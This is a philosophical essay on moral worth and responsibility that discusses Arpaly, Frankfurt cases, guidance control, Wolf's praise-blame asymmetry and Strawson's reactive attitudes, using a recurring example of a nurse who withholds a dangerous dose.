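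A compromise is possible, because Arpaly accepts that people can earn partial credit when they care about only some of the things that make an act right. In her example, she cheers up a sad student by telling him that someone liked his work. This is true, but she would have said it even if it were false, which would have been objectionably paternalistic. She still deserves some credit for her kindness. Similarly, part of what makes it right to withhold the dose may be that a ward is safer when everyone can rely on the same procedures. A nurse who cares about this has responded to one of the reasons for withholding it, even if she gives no thought to the patient.

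### Rightness, results and character

All three nurses do the right thing, so the rightness of an act does not determine how much credit its agent deserves. Arpaly makes the same point with two people who give equal amounts to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely on her accountant's advice. She thinks any moral theory can accept this. Kant never denied that the shopkeeper does the right thing, although people often say that Kantians care about motives and utilitarians only about results. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that the motive has nothing to do with whether an act is right but makes a great difference to what we think of the agent.

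The credit an agent deserves does not depend on good results either. Kant wrote that a good will would shine "like a jewel" even if it failed to achieve its goals. If the patient had died that night of an unrelated heart attack, the nurse would deserve just as much credit for withholding the dose. But good intentions can't give moral worth to an act that is not right. When Eve gives Sasha poison believing it will help him, she is not to blame, but Arpaly reports that philosophers who write about moral worth agree that her act has no moral worth.

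Moral worth also differs from good character, because it belongs to a single act. A kind nurse may withhold one dose just to avoid trouble, and a callous nurse may for once act out of concern for a patient. Arpaly's extreme example is Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record bouts of compassion for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness. She imagines that he is tired one evening, gives in to his compassion and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, he deserves very little praise. His compassion is shallow, since he usually overcomes it easily, whereas Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to override what he has learned about right and wrong.

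The depth of a person's concern also helps explain why people sometimes deserve more credit for doing something difficult. Someone who goes on helping others through a severe depression shows that she cares about them deeply. Someone who gives to charity because the phone rang and her credit card was within reach may have a good reason, but she doesn't seem to care very much. Kant described a man who feels nothing for other people and has to force himself to help them. Arpaly thinks his struggle may count against him, because even on a good day he cares barely enough to act. An act that is hard because of depression or grief can therefore deserve more praise than one that is hard because the agent cares little.

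### Why a good record may not reveal the motive

The nurse's record is evidence of her motive, but it doesn't settle what her motive is. Arpaly considers a teacher called Steve who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. This reflects well on him because it suggests that he is devoted to his students. But if Steve has a blind work ethic, and would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory, the same attendance doesn't reflect particularly well on him. A teacher who came to care deeply about his students only a few months ago could also be as devoted as a colleague who always had. People would wait to see whether his devotion lasted, but only because they couldn't yet tell how deep it was.

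A nurse may have refused every dangerous order for twenty years. On a well-run ward, concern for patients, fear of a reprimand and respect for the rules would each have led her to do this. Another twenty years under the same conditions would show that she is reliable, but would do little to show which motive she has. Similarly, even if programs can act for moral reasons, the record of a prescription checker that never misses an error does little to show whether it acts for them.

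To tell the motives apart, we would need a case in which they lead to different acts. A dangerous order that breaks no written rule, on a night when nobody would find out, would separate concern for the patient from the other two. Arpaly suggests a way to separate concern for what makes acts right from concern for duty. She imagines two people who have always acted well, until a clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. The one who cares about duty as such starts doing it, while the other still refuses. On the ward, two nurses with identical records might likewise act differently after a persuasive consultant convinces them that they have a duty to give whatever the doctor orders.

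Even then, a single act would not conclusively show the agent's motive. A nurse who gives the dose may be exhausted rather than dutiful, and one who refuses may just dislike the consultant. Arpaly points out that what people do is often a poor guide to what they care about. A corrupt lawyer may be more likely to return a borrowed book on time than an activist who has devoted her life to global justice. Kant thought that people can't be sure of their own motives either, so the nurse may not know whether she would have withheld the dose if nobody had been watching.

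## The capacities a responsible agent needs

To withhold the dose for the patient's sake, the nurse must be able to recognise that his safety is a reason to withhold it, and to act on that reason. Many philosophers have thought that she must also be able to do otherwise, an idea that underlies the excuse "I had no choice". In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called this idea the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Philosophers who disagreed about almost everything else about free will accepted the principle, but Frankfurt argued that it is false.

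### Jones and Black

In one of Frankfurt's examples, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. But he might take the threat seriously and still act only on his original decision. The threat would have made him do it anyway, so in one sense he could not have avoided it, yet he seems as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. This suggests that we excuse people who give in to threats because the threat explains what they did, not because they had no alternative.

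A critic could say that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against the act, Black will make him decide to do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons. He could not have done otherwise, but Black had no effect on what he did. Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse Jones, or to refuse him praise if the act was good.

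Black's control over the decision matters, as well as his control over the act. Suppose the drug has to go through a pump that blocks any dose that large. The nurse doesn't know this, and she withholds the dose. She could not have given it, but she could have decided to give it and tried. John Locke described a similar case, in which a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that he cannot avoid staying but can avoid deciding to stay, since he could protest or try to get out. A defender of the principle can therefore say that the man is responsible only for his decision. This answer doesn't work for Jones, because he could not have decided differently either.

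Frankfurt proposed instead that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. The word "only" matters because someone may act partly because he has no alternative and partly because he really wants to, and Frankfurt thinks such a person may well be responsible.

### The dilemma objection

Black has to know what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Critics, including Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet, replied with a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, something has already determined what Jones will decide, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided differently after it appeared, so he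 had an alternative. Either way, the example does not clearly show someone who is responsible without having an alternative.

Frankfurt answered in 2006 that he meant the example mainly to show that making an act unavoidable is different from bringing it about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even if determinism makes an act unavoidable, a person may still do it because they want to. If they act for their own reasons, it is irrelevant whether they could have done something else.

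This reply saves the lesson of the example, but it will not satisfy everyone who is worried about determinism. Black makes Jones's act unavoidable without causing it, because he never intervenes. If determinism is true, however, the causes that make the act unavoidable also produce it, by producing Jones's reasons. Someone could therefore agree that Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility and still think that these causes matter.

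Other philosophers have tried to repair the example. In a version by Derk Pereboom, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him, and nothing determines whether one will. A neuroscientist has secretly planted a device in his brain that would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. None does, and he cheats without the device acting. Nothing guaranteed his choice in advance, but he could not have chosen differently. One could object that Joe might at least have thought harder about whether it was wrong. That would only have set off the device, but it would still have been a better response than the one he gave.

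### Guidance control

If Frankfurt is right, responsibility depends on what actually led Jones to act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea most fully in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish regulative control, which requires alternatives, from guidance control, which does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of Sally, who is driving a car with dual controls. She steers to the right and the instructor lets her, but he would have turned the car that way himself if she had tried to go anywhere else. Sally has guidance control of the car even though she could not have made it go in another direction.

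Fischer and Ravizza think that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has it when the process that leads to her act is her own and responsive to reasons. They call the process that leads to an act a mechanism, and it might be ordinary deliberation, a habit or an irresistible urge.

They look at the mechanism because of cases like Jones and Black. If Jones had seen a good reason to decide differently, Black would have stopped him from acting on it, so Jones himself seems unable to respond to such a reason. But Black's interference would have been a different mechanism from the one that actually led to the decision, which was Jones's own deliberation. Without interference, deliberation of that kind could have led to a different decision if the reasons had been different.

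A mechanism becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it, which normally happens as she grows up. A child learns that her choices affect the world and comes to accept that other people can fairly resent or thank her for them. She must also have good evidence for seeing herself this way. The requirement is meant to rule out, among other things, a mechanism that someone else has secretly installed.

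Responsiveness to reasons also has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza reject two simpler standards in favour of a moderate one.

The stricter standard would require that the mechanism always lead the person to do what she has sufficient reason to do. This would excuse too many people, because weakness of will would always be an excuse. *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (Russell, 2024) discusses Susan Wolf's example of Rose, a professor who watches television when she ought to be grading papers. Rose can see what she ought to do but doesn't do it, and the stricter standard would excuse her.

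The looser standard requires only that some possible reason would have changed the person's mind. Suppose the doctor would have corrected his order only if the patient had been wearing a green hat. He would meet this standard, but he would seem insane.

Fischer and Ravizza require an agent's receptivity to reasons to follow an understandable pattern. A doctor who could see the danger in ten times the right dose, but not in twenty times, would not meet this requirement. The pattern must also be grounded in reality and include some moral reasons, so a clever agent who could recognise only reasons of self-interest would not be morally responsible.

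They require much less reactivity. The same mechanism need only lead the person, in at least one possible situation, to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any of them. Rose would presumably turn off the television if her dean knocked on the door, so she can't say that she was unable to stop watching.

Fischer and Ravizza's standard seems too weak. A nurse might be so terrified of a consultant that she would disobey him only if the ward were on fire. The standard seems to make her responsible for giving a dose he insisted on, but the fact that a fire would overcome her fear does not show that she could have overcome it for the patient's sake. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, such as panic, but then they need a way to tell when two mechanisms are the same.

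A related objection is that people respond to reasons and mechanisms don't. A nurse can wonder whether a dose is safe, but her deliberation can't. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a mechanism is just the way she comes to act, but there may be several ways to describe it. Suppose the doctor was exhausted after sixteen hours on duty when he wrote the order. If the mechanism was deliberation, it would have caught the mistake on most days, but if it was deliberation after sixteen hours on duty, it might rarely have done so. Whether he is to blame could depend on which description we choose, and Fischer and Ravizza mostly rely on intuition to choose it.

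It may be better to say that the person is responsive to reasons, and to explain Jones's case by distinguishing two kinds of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he still has the skill, but he has no chance to use it. Similarly, Jones keeps his ability to respond to reasons as long as Black leaves his brain alone. We would still have to decide whether exhaustion took away the doctor's ability or only made it harder to use, but that is a familiar question.

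### Deepest values and the case of JoJo

Some philosophers think a responsible agent's act need only express what she most deeply wants or values. Frankfurt defended such a view in 1971. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, explains that for Frankfurt, people have free will if they can form effective desires about which of their other desires will lead them to act. An ordinary thief may be content to act on his desire to steal, but a kleptomaniac may be moved by a desire he does not want to act on, and so lack free will in that respect.

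Watson objects that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it. He instead treats the person's values, or what she judges to be good, as central. But he admits that neither view deals with brainwashing. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might be perfectly happy with the desires their conditioning gave them.

Wolf's objection to real-self theories, that a bad upbringing can shape a person's values, applies to both views. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) describes JoJo, who grows up sharing the values of his father, a brutal dictator, and becomes just as cruel. His cruelty expresses his deepest values, but Wolf denies that he is responsible for it, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong or to correct his values. For Wolf, responsible people must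 be sane, which includes being able to recognise and appreciate what really matters. They need not have created their own values from nothing, since nobody could do that.

According to Russell, Wolf thinks such cases explain why people give less than full responsibility to the slaveowners of the 1850s and the Nazis of the 1930s. Many readers will find this too generous. Huck Finn is one reason to doubt it, since he had the same kind of upbringing and still came to respect Jim. Wolf herself noted that many people with deprived childhoods do not become criminals. A terrible upbringing is therefore not enough to show that someone was unable to see what was wrong with his acts, because he may have been able to see it but preferred not to.

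JoJo's case is meant to leave no such doubt, but people may not judge even him as Wolf expects. She relied on what she took to be ordinary intuitions about JoJo, but *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data do not seem to support her claim. Such data can't settle whether he deserves blame, but they weaken an argument based on what people find obvious. Perhaps people who blame JoJo have attributability in mind rather than accountability.

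### The asymmetry between praise and blame

If a bad upbringing can excuse JoJo, a good upbringing might seem to take away the credit of someone whose parents taught her to be so kind that she could not be cruel. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, denied this. Her argument, including what she added in her book *Freedom within Reason* (1990), runs roughly as follows:

1. The freedom that responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons.
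2. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has this ability, because she is using it.
3. So she is free enough to deserve praise, even if she could not have done otherwise.
4. Someone who does wrong is not using this ability, so she has it only if she could have acted differently.
5. So she deserves blame only if she could have done otherwise.

JoJo's case supports the first premise because he lacks the ability that the premise describes. Wolf also describes a woman who sees a boy drowning in the sea and jumps in without stopping to deliberate. Given her character and the circumstances, she could not have done anything else, because she understands the situation so well and her moral commitment is so strong. Being able to ignore every good reason for saving the boy would not make her freer in any way worth wanting.

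Acting for the right reasons is as essential here as it is to moral worth. In *Freedom and Reason*, Allen repeats Wolf's example of someone who is generous only to please his mother, and who would not deserve credit for his generosity even if he could not have been less generous.

Wolf requires alternatives for blame but not for praise because she thinks responsibility depends on the ability to do the right thing. A person who acts well is already using that ability, while a person who acts badly has it only if he could have acted otherwise. Allen doubts that the two requirements fit together, but both follow from this premise. Allen's more serious worry is that if nothing about a wrongdoer determines that he will do wrong, his act looks more like an accident than something he should answer for.

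Wolf's answer depends on distinguishing psychological determinism from physical determinism. According to Russell, Wolf thinks Rose would not be to blame for watching television if her psychology had made it impossible for her to grade the papers. But Wolf thinks Rose could be to blame even if the laws of physics determined every movement of her body, because these laws do not interfere with her skills the way a compulsion does. R. Jay Wallace objects that people who worry about determinism will ask why a physical impossibility should matter less than a psychological one. If Wolf has no good answer and determinism is true, nobody deserves blame, but people could still deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

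Dana Nelkin defends a modified version of Wolf's view. She argues partly from the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people are obliged to do only what they are able to do. If someone is to blame for an act, she ought not to have done it, so she must have been able to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Trent, who coughs loudly during a lecture because an insect has flown into his mouth. If the speaker is annoyed, Trent can fairly ask what he should have done instead. The principle doesn't imply that someone who deserves praise could have acted differently. She did what she ought to have done, so the principle implies only that she was able to do it.

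Russell quotes Gary Watson's remark in 2013 that Wolf and Nelkin were, as far as he knew, the only people who held this view. Others have defended versions of it since. Moya (2014) argues in *Alternatives and responsibility* that blame requires alternatives but praise does not. For praise, he relies on cases like that of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have refused to recant with the words "I can do no other".

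Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, defends a more restricted claim, that responsibility for praiseworthy acts does not always require the ability to act otherwise. He argues that moral norms not only settle which acts are right but also guide deliberation, and sometimes forbid people even to treat an act as an option. For instance, a nurse who considered giving the overdose to get the doctor into trouble would already have gone wrong, whatever she decided. If morality requires her not to consider it, it would be odd if she deserved credit only when she could have given the overdose.

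### Hero and Villain

Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, agree with Wolf that people can deserve praise for acts they could not have avoided, but they think people can deserve blame for such acts too. They support this with two cases modelled on Jones and Black. In "Hero", Martha sees a child struggling in the water and rescues her. Martha never thinks of doing anything else, but if she had, overwhelming guilt would have made her jump in anyway. In "Villain", Joe decides to push a child off a pier. His accomplice Max, worried that Joe might waver, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would force him to go through with it. Joe does not waver, so the device does nothing, and the child drowns.

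Joe could not have done otherwise, but he is surely to blame. Fischer and Ravizza think Wolf overlooked such cases because her examples of blameless wrongdoers all involve something that actually affects what the person does, such as kleptomania. Max's device would have affected Joe only if he had wavered. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that neither praise nor blame requires the ability to do otherwise.

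Nelkin answers that Joe does have the ability that blame requires. He has the skills to see that he shouldn't push the child and to stop himself, and the device doesn't interfere with them while it is idle. Fischer and Ravizza read Wolf's definition of ability differently. They take it to require that nothing prevent a person from using her skills, and the device would prevent Joe from using his if he tried to refrain.

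This is partly a dispute about the word "able". Both sides blame Joe, and both could excuse JoJo if he really cannot recognise moral reasons. They could still disagree about people who recognise such reasons but whose actual psychology makes it inevitable that they will act badly. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a weaker asymmetry might hold when something that actually operates makes an act inevitable. Some people could then deserve praise for good acts of this kind, though nobody would deserve blame for bad ones. They doubt that this would do much to ease the traditional worries about free will, but it would be enough for the rescuer to deserve credit.

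### Credit without the ability to act badly

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid would not have given a person credit for acting well if she literally could not have done otherwise. An ancient author had said that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that this praises only Cato's constitution, which was "no more the work of Cato, than his existence".

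According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who share Reid's worry commonly say that Luther deserves praise if earlier choices, which he could have made differently, helped to form the conscience that later left him no alternative. On this view, a nurse who had taught herself to stand up to doctors until she could no longer give in to them would also deserve credit, but a nurse who had always been too kind to harm a patient, without ever struggling to become so, would deserve none. That seems harsh if both nurses withhold the dose because they see what it would do to the patient.

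An agent that could not have acted badly might still deserve credit if it acts on moral reasons. Reid is right that the inability to act badly does not itself deserve credit, since a locked drug cabinet is also unable to give anyone an overdose. But the rescuer in Wolf's example is unable to stand by because she sees that a boy is drowning and cares about it, and she would have stayed on the beach if she had seen that he was only playing. Similarly, a nurse who could never bring herself to give a dangerous dose might readily give the same amount to a patient who had built up a tolerance and needed it, whereas the cabinet would stay locked whether or not the patient needed the drug.

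## What holding someone responsible is, and what justifies it

The patient's daughter thanks the nurse, and the ward manager reprimands the doctor. Both are holding someone responsible. Philosophers disagree about what that involves and what justifies it.

### Good will, ill will and indifference

Strawson began "Freedom and Resentment" with a dispute about determinism. People he called optimists thought that praise, blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they influence behaviour in useful ways. Pessimists replied that usefulness was the wrong sort of reason, since a person must deserve blame, and nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson agreed that the optimists had left something out, but he thought he could supply it without showing that determinism was false.

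He looked for it in ordinary dealings between people, who care a great deal about one another's attitudes towards them. You will reasonably feel grateful to someone who benefits you out of good will, but not to someone who benefits you as a side effect of some other plan, even if you are just as well off. If the nurse had held back the drug to sell it, the patient would have been equally safe, but his daughter would have had no reason to thank the nurse. Philosophers now say that such feelings respond to a person's quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that her conduct shows.

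According to Strawson, these feelings also rest on a demand that other people show us some regard. We feel resentment when someone seems to have ignored this demand, indignation when the victim is someone else, and guilt when we have ignored it ourselves. So the manager can be indignant at the doctor's carelessness without having been in danger herself. The demand explains gratitude less well, because people are often most grateful for good will they could not have demanded.

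Strawson used the term "participant attitude" for being open to these feelings towards another person. He contrasted it with the objective attitude, which is seeing someone as a person to manage, treat, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Someone who takes it towards another person can talk and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

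People naturally take this attitude towards someone with severe delusions. They can also take it towards ordinary adults for a while, perhaps for relief from the strain of a relationship. A safety officer might study how tired doctors come to write wrong doses without asking whether to resent a particular doctor. Parents mix the two attitudes, because small children only gradually become people whom others can properly resent or thank. Strawson compared the way adults treat them to rehearsals that slowly turn into real performances. Some of the praise a toddler gets for sharing her toys may be a rehearsal of this kind.

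### Strawson's answer to determinism

Strawson then asked whether people should give up the reactive attitudes if they came to believe in determinism. His argument that they should not runs roughly as follows:

1. People withhold resentment from someone who has an excuse, and they suspend the reactive attitudes in general towards someone who is exempt.
2. Determinism does not imply that everyone always has an excuse. It does not follow from determinism, for instance, that nobody ever knows what he is doing.
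3. Determinism does not imply that everyone is exempt either, because exemptions are for people who are abnormal or immature, and abnormality can't be the universal condition.
4. So determinism gives no reason to suspend these attitudes towards everyone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Russell's reply to the third step. Even if determinism doesn't show that everyone is abnormal, it might show that normal people lack an ability that responsibility requires. Similarly, everyone could be too short to reach a certain shelf, even though not everyone can be shorter than average.

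Rajendra Prasad found a gap in Strawson's argument that remains even if all its premises are true. De Mesel (2022) explains in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that determinism might make resentment inappropriate without giving anyone an excuse or an exemption. Strawson could close the gap by adding that only excuses and exemptions make resentment inappropriate, but then he would be assuming what he set out to prove. In 1995, Strawson admitted that Prasad was right.

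He then gave a more traditional answer. De Mesel reports that, for Strawson, people act freely, and so responsibly, when they are under no overwhelming compulsion and have the resources and opportunity to act differently. They must also know what they are doing, be aware of other possibilities, and choose in the light of their own beliefs and attitudes. Strawson saw no conflict between these conditions and the idea that every event has a cause, and he was content to be a "mere compatibilist" like David Hume. Pessimists can reply with the Consequence Argument, so this answer returns Strawson to the debate he had hoped to leave.

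Strawson also had a reply that does not depend on the flawed argument. He thought it practically inconceivable that people would give up the reactive attitudes because of a theory, since having ordinary relationships means being open to these attitudes. He added that if people could choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and that the truth of determinism would not bear on that choice.

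*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that the text does not fit a reading often given of his main point, that people are psychologically incapable of giving these attitudes up. Such an incapacity would also be a weak defence of blame, just as being unable to stop fearing spiders does not show that spiders are dangerous. The point about gains and losses is a better defence, although a pessimist could answer that it shows only that we would be better off blaming people, not that they deserve it.

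### Can a whole community be wrong?

Strawson thought that people can criticise particular reactions, but that the framework of reactive attitudes as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. Some readers take him to mean that people are responsible because others hold them responsible, not the other way round. If so, a community's habits of blame would seem to be beyond criticism. But if everyone in a hospital blames the most junior nurse for whatever goes wrong on her shift, she is surely not responsible for a mistake in the pharmacy just because they resent her for it.

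R. Jay Wallace has an answer to this objection in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He argues that whether people are responsible depends on whether it would be fair to hold them responsible. He finds it hard to make sense of facts about responsibility that have nothing to do with human practices. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks our practices are organised around a commitment to fairness. So the nurse's colleagues are wrong by a standard they would presumably accept.

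A critic could ask whether it would still be wrong to blame the junior nurse in a community that did not care about fairness. If it would, then at least one standard does not depend on what the community does. Wallace could accept this, but he would be conceding most of the critic's point.

Strawson's later work suggests another answer. De Mesel thinks Strawson separated the question of when someone counts as responsible from the question of why people have the idea of responsibility. On this reading, the reactive attitudes explain why people have the idea, but whether someone counts as responsible depends on conditions such as knowing what one is doing. Everyone in a hospital could be mistaken about whether a nurse met those conditions.

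Angela Smith raises a different objection to Wallace, that the fairness of blaming someone can depend on things unrelated to whether he is responsible. If the doctor's wife died this morning, it may be unfair to reproach him today for an order he wrote last week, but he is no less to blame for it. Maher argues in *On being and holding responsible* that this does not undermine Wallace's approach. A natural reply is that Wallace does not equate holding people responsible with reproaching them. On his account, it is enough to believe that a reactive emotion would be appropriate if they did wrong, as Fischer (1996) explains in a review of Wallace's book. The manager could fairly believe this about the doctor today without saying so.

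### Emotion, relationship and conversation

Wallace counts only resentment, indignation and guilt as reactive emotions. Fischer explains that Wallace groups these three because a belief that someone has broken a moral expectation explains each of them, whereas the emotions on Strawson's longer list share no such explanation. But the shorter list leaves out gratitude. On Wallace's account, holding the nurse responsible means being ready to resent her if she does wrong, which hardly describes what the daughter is doing when she thanks the nurse.

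Telech complains that philosophers have built features of blame, such as demands, violated rights and sanctions, into their idea of responsibility in general. To extend Wallace's account to praise, we would have to add positive emotions to match his negative ones. The patient's gratitude would correspond to resentment, a bystander's admiration to indignation, and the nurse's justified pride to guilt. These emotions would have to rest on the belief that she showed good will, since she may have done no more than morality required.

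According to T. M. Scanlon, we blame people when we judge that their attitudes have impaired their relationship with us and we change our side of the relationship to match. He does not think this has to involve an emotion. If a friend makes cruel jokes about you at a party, you might stop confiding in him, whether or not you are angry. Scanlon says we can blame strangers too, because all people stand in a basic moral relationship, which someone can damage without having met you.

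On Scanlon's account, blaming someone involves changing one's relationship with him in response to what his conduct shows about his attitudes. A pharmacist might start double-checking a doctor's orders simply because he makes mistakes, as she would double-check a faulty tablet counter. She blames him if she also trusts him less as a colleague because he didn't care enough to check.

Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, calls this a "withdrawal" account and contrasts it with angry blame, which shows that a relationship still matters to us. A manager who storms into the doctor's office may be more committed to working with him than one who quietly takes him off the rota. Wallace does not claim that all blame is angry. Portmore, in *Self-Blame, Non-Moral Blame, and Blame for the Non-Agential*, thinks many accounts, Scanlon's included, fail to capture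 how varied blame is. People blame the dead, for example, and blame themselves for bad taste or playing badly in a match.

If Scanlon's account of blame were extended to praise, praising someone would involve a closer relationship with them because of the good will they have shown. The daughter might trust the nurse more and feel indebted to her. Praise would then require more than words, so a manager who congratulated the nurse but kept ignoring her warnings would not really have given her credit.

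Michael McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. An action can convey a person's regard for others, much as a remark conveys a thought. Blame is a reply to the action, and the person blamed can then answer with an excuse, a justification or an apology. The manager may take the doctor's order to mean that he didn't think the patient was worth a minute's checking. If he answers that the records showed another patient's weight, he is correcting her interpretation. The comparison also helps to explain why small children are exempt, since they can't yet follow such an exchange. It is less helpful for understanding blame of the dead, who can't answer.

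When this conversation is about praise, the nurse's act conveys her concern for the patient, and the daughter acknowledges that concern by thanking her. The nurse can then accept the thanks or correct the daughter. If she says "I was only following the rule", she may be declining credit for concern she didn't feel, much as the doctor can reject blame for carelessness he wasn't guilty of.

### Desert

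These accounts describe what people do when they hold someone responsible, but not why they should. The most familiar reason is desert. In what philosophers call the basic sense, the doctor deserves blame and the nurse deserves credit just because of what they did and why, whether or not blaming or praising them would do any good. This explains why it is wrong to blame an innocent person, even when it would be useful.

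It is less clear what a wrongdoer deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several recent attempts to identify the thoughts involved in resentment. Rosen thinks they include the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. According to Graham, the thought is only that he has violated a moral requirement of respect. Wallace likewise denies that anger by its nature includes a wish to harm its target. The milder the treatment a wrongdoer is said to deserve, the easier it is to believe that he deserves it. Credit should be even easier to defend, since nobody has to suffer for the nurse to receive it.

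Derk Pereboom uses cases of manipulation to argue that no one deserves praise or blame in the basic sense. Suppose scientists secretly control a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill someone. He may meet all the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility, since he acts on his own desires and could respond to reasons, but he doesn't seem to deserve blame. If determinism is true, an ordinary killer's selfishness and decision also result from causes outside his control, so Pereboom sees no relevant difference between the two men. He thinks people would be no more deserving if their decisions were partly a matter of chance. By the same reasoning, a nurse wouldn't deserve basic credit for her kindness.

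Fischer and Ravizza could answer that the process the scientists installed is not the man's own, since he never took responsibility for it. But Pereboom has versions in which the manipulation happened long ago and the man has grown up with its results, so this answer may not cover every case. A compatibilist could also reverse the argument. If an ordinary killer clearly deserves blame, and nothing important distinguishes him from the manipulated one, then the manipulated killer deserves it too. Which conclusion we should draw depends on whether we are more confident that the ordinary killer deserves blame or that the manipulated one does not.

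Pereboom would still keep much of ordinary blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the purposes he thinks it can serve without appealing to desert: protecting potential victims, reconciling people with one another, and helping wrongdoers improve morally. The manager could still tell the doctor that he had done wrong, ask him why, and stop him from prescribing until he had retrained. But she could not justify making him feel worse simply on the grounds that he deserved it.

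Pereboom's proposal seems to preserve more of ordinary relationships than Strawson's contrast between the participant and objective attitudes would suggest. If the manager asks the doctor for his reasons and hopes that he will make peace with the patient, she is treating him as someone she can reason with, rather than taking the objective attitude and seeing him as a problem to manage.

### Influence on future conduct

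The philosopher Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that the purpose of punishment and reward is to give people motives. He thought asking who is responsible just means asking to whom we should apply a motive in order to get the result we want. He also thought civilised people should stop defending punishment as retaliation for past wrongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smart similarly thought that calling people responsible for something they did means that they would not have done it if they had been given a motive not to.

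This explains some familiar excuses. Blaming a guest for a muscle spasm is pointless because no motive could have prevented it, but a rebuke may well make a careless doctor check his next order. But Smart's test seems too easy to pass, since it would make a dog responsible for climbing onto the sofa if the offer of a biscuit would have kept it off.

A more serious problem is that blaming an innocent person can also have good effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Wallace's objection that we blame a particular person for a past wrong, whereas someone who wants good results must consider everyone a response might influence. If the manager publicly blamed a nurse who had done nothing wrong, the rest of the staff might be more careful for months.

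A defender of Schlick could reply that the staff would soon find out, and that people stop paying attention to blame once they know it is arbitrary, so a hospital that blames only the guilty would probably get better results in the long run. That may be true, but the reply makes the wrong done to the nurse depend on how likely people are to discover it, and blaming the nurse would be just as wrong if the manager could keep the secret.

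Strawson thought the optimists were right about the effects of blame but had forgotten that it expresses what people actually feel. He added that we can't understand why blame works unless we remember this. If the doctor found out that the manager wasn't indignant and had chosen her tone because a training manual recommended it, he might take her rebuke less seriously. Thanks can lose their effect in the same way. A nurse who discovers that her manager thanks one member of staff every Friday to reduce turnover will probably be less pleased when her turn comes.

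### Cultivating moral agency

Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer have also developed forward-looking accounts, but theirs avoid some of these problems. Vargas argues that our whole system of praise and blame is justified because it helps people become better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them. Schlick would be satisfied if the doctor checked his orders, whatever his motive, but Vargas would also want him to see why the patient's safety matters.

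Only the system as a whole needs this justification, so people don't have to calculate the benefits of each act of praise or blame. Football has a penalty rule because it makes the game better, but a referee should award a penalty because there was a foul, not because another goal would make the match more exciting. Similarly, the manager should ask whether the doctor did wrong, not whether blaming him would do him good. The justification also gives her a reason not to blame an innocent nurse, since people would learn little about moral reasons from a system that ignored who had done what.

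McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as justifying holding people responsible by its consequences, while also respecting natural human attitudes and taking an interest in everyday practice. Other readers think he regarded social benefits as the wrong kind of reason for blame. Both readings have some support in the text. Strawson complained of the optimists' "one-eyed utilitarianism", but he also wrote that their view would be right if they changed it radically enough.

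The difficulty with justifying the system as a whole is that some people are beyond its influence. If the doctor is dying and will never prescribe again, blaming him won't make him a better moral agent. Vargas could reply that the rules have to be general to work at all, as in football. But the manager might know that this case is an exception and that nobody else will ever hear what she says. It would then be hard to explain why she should follow the general rule, unless the doctor deserves the blame.

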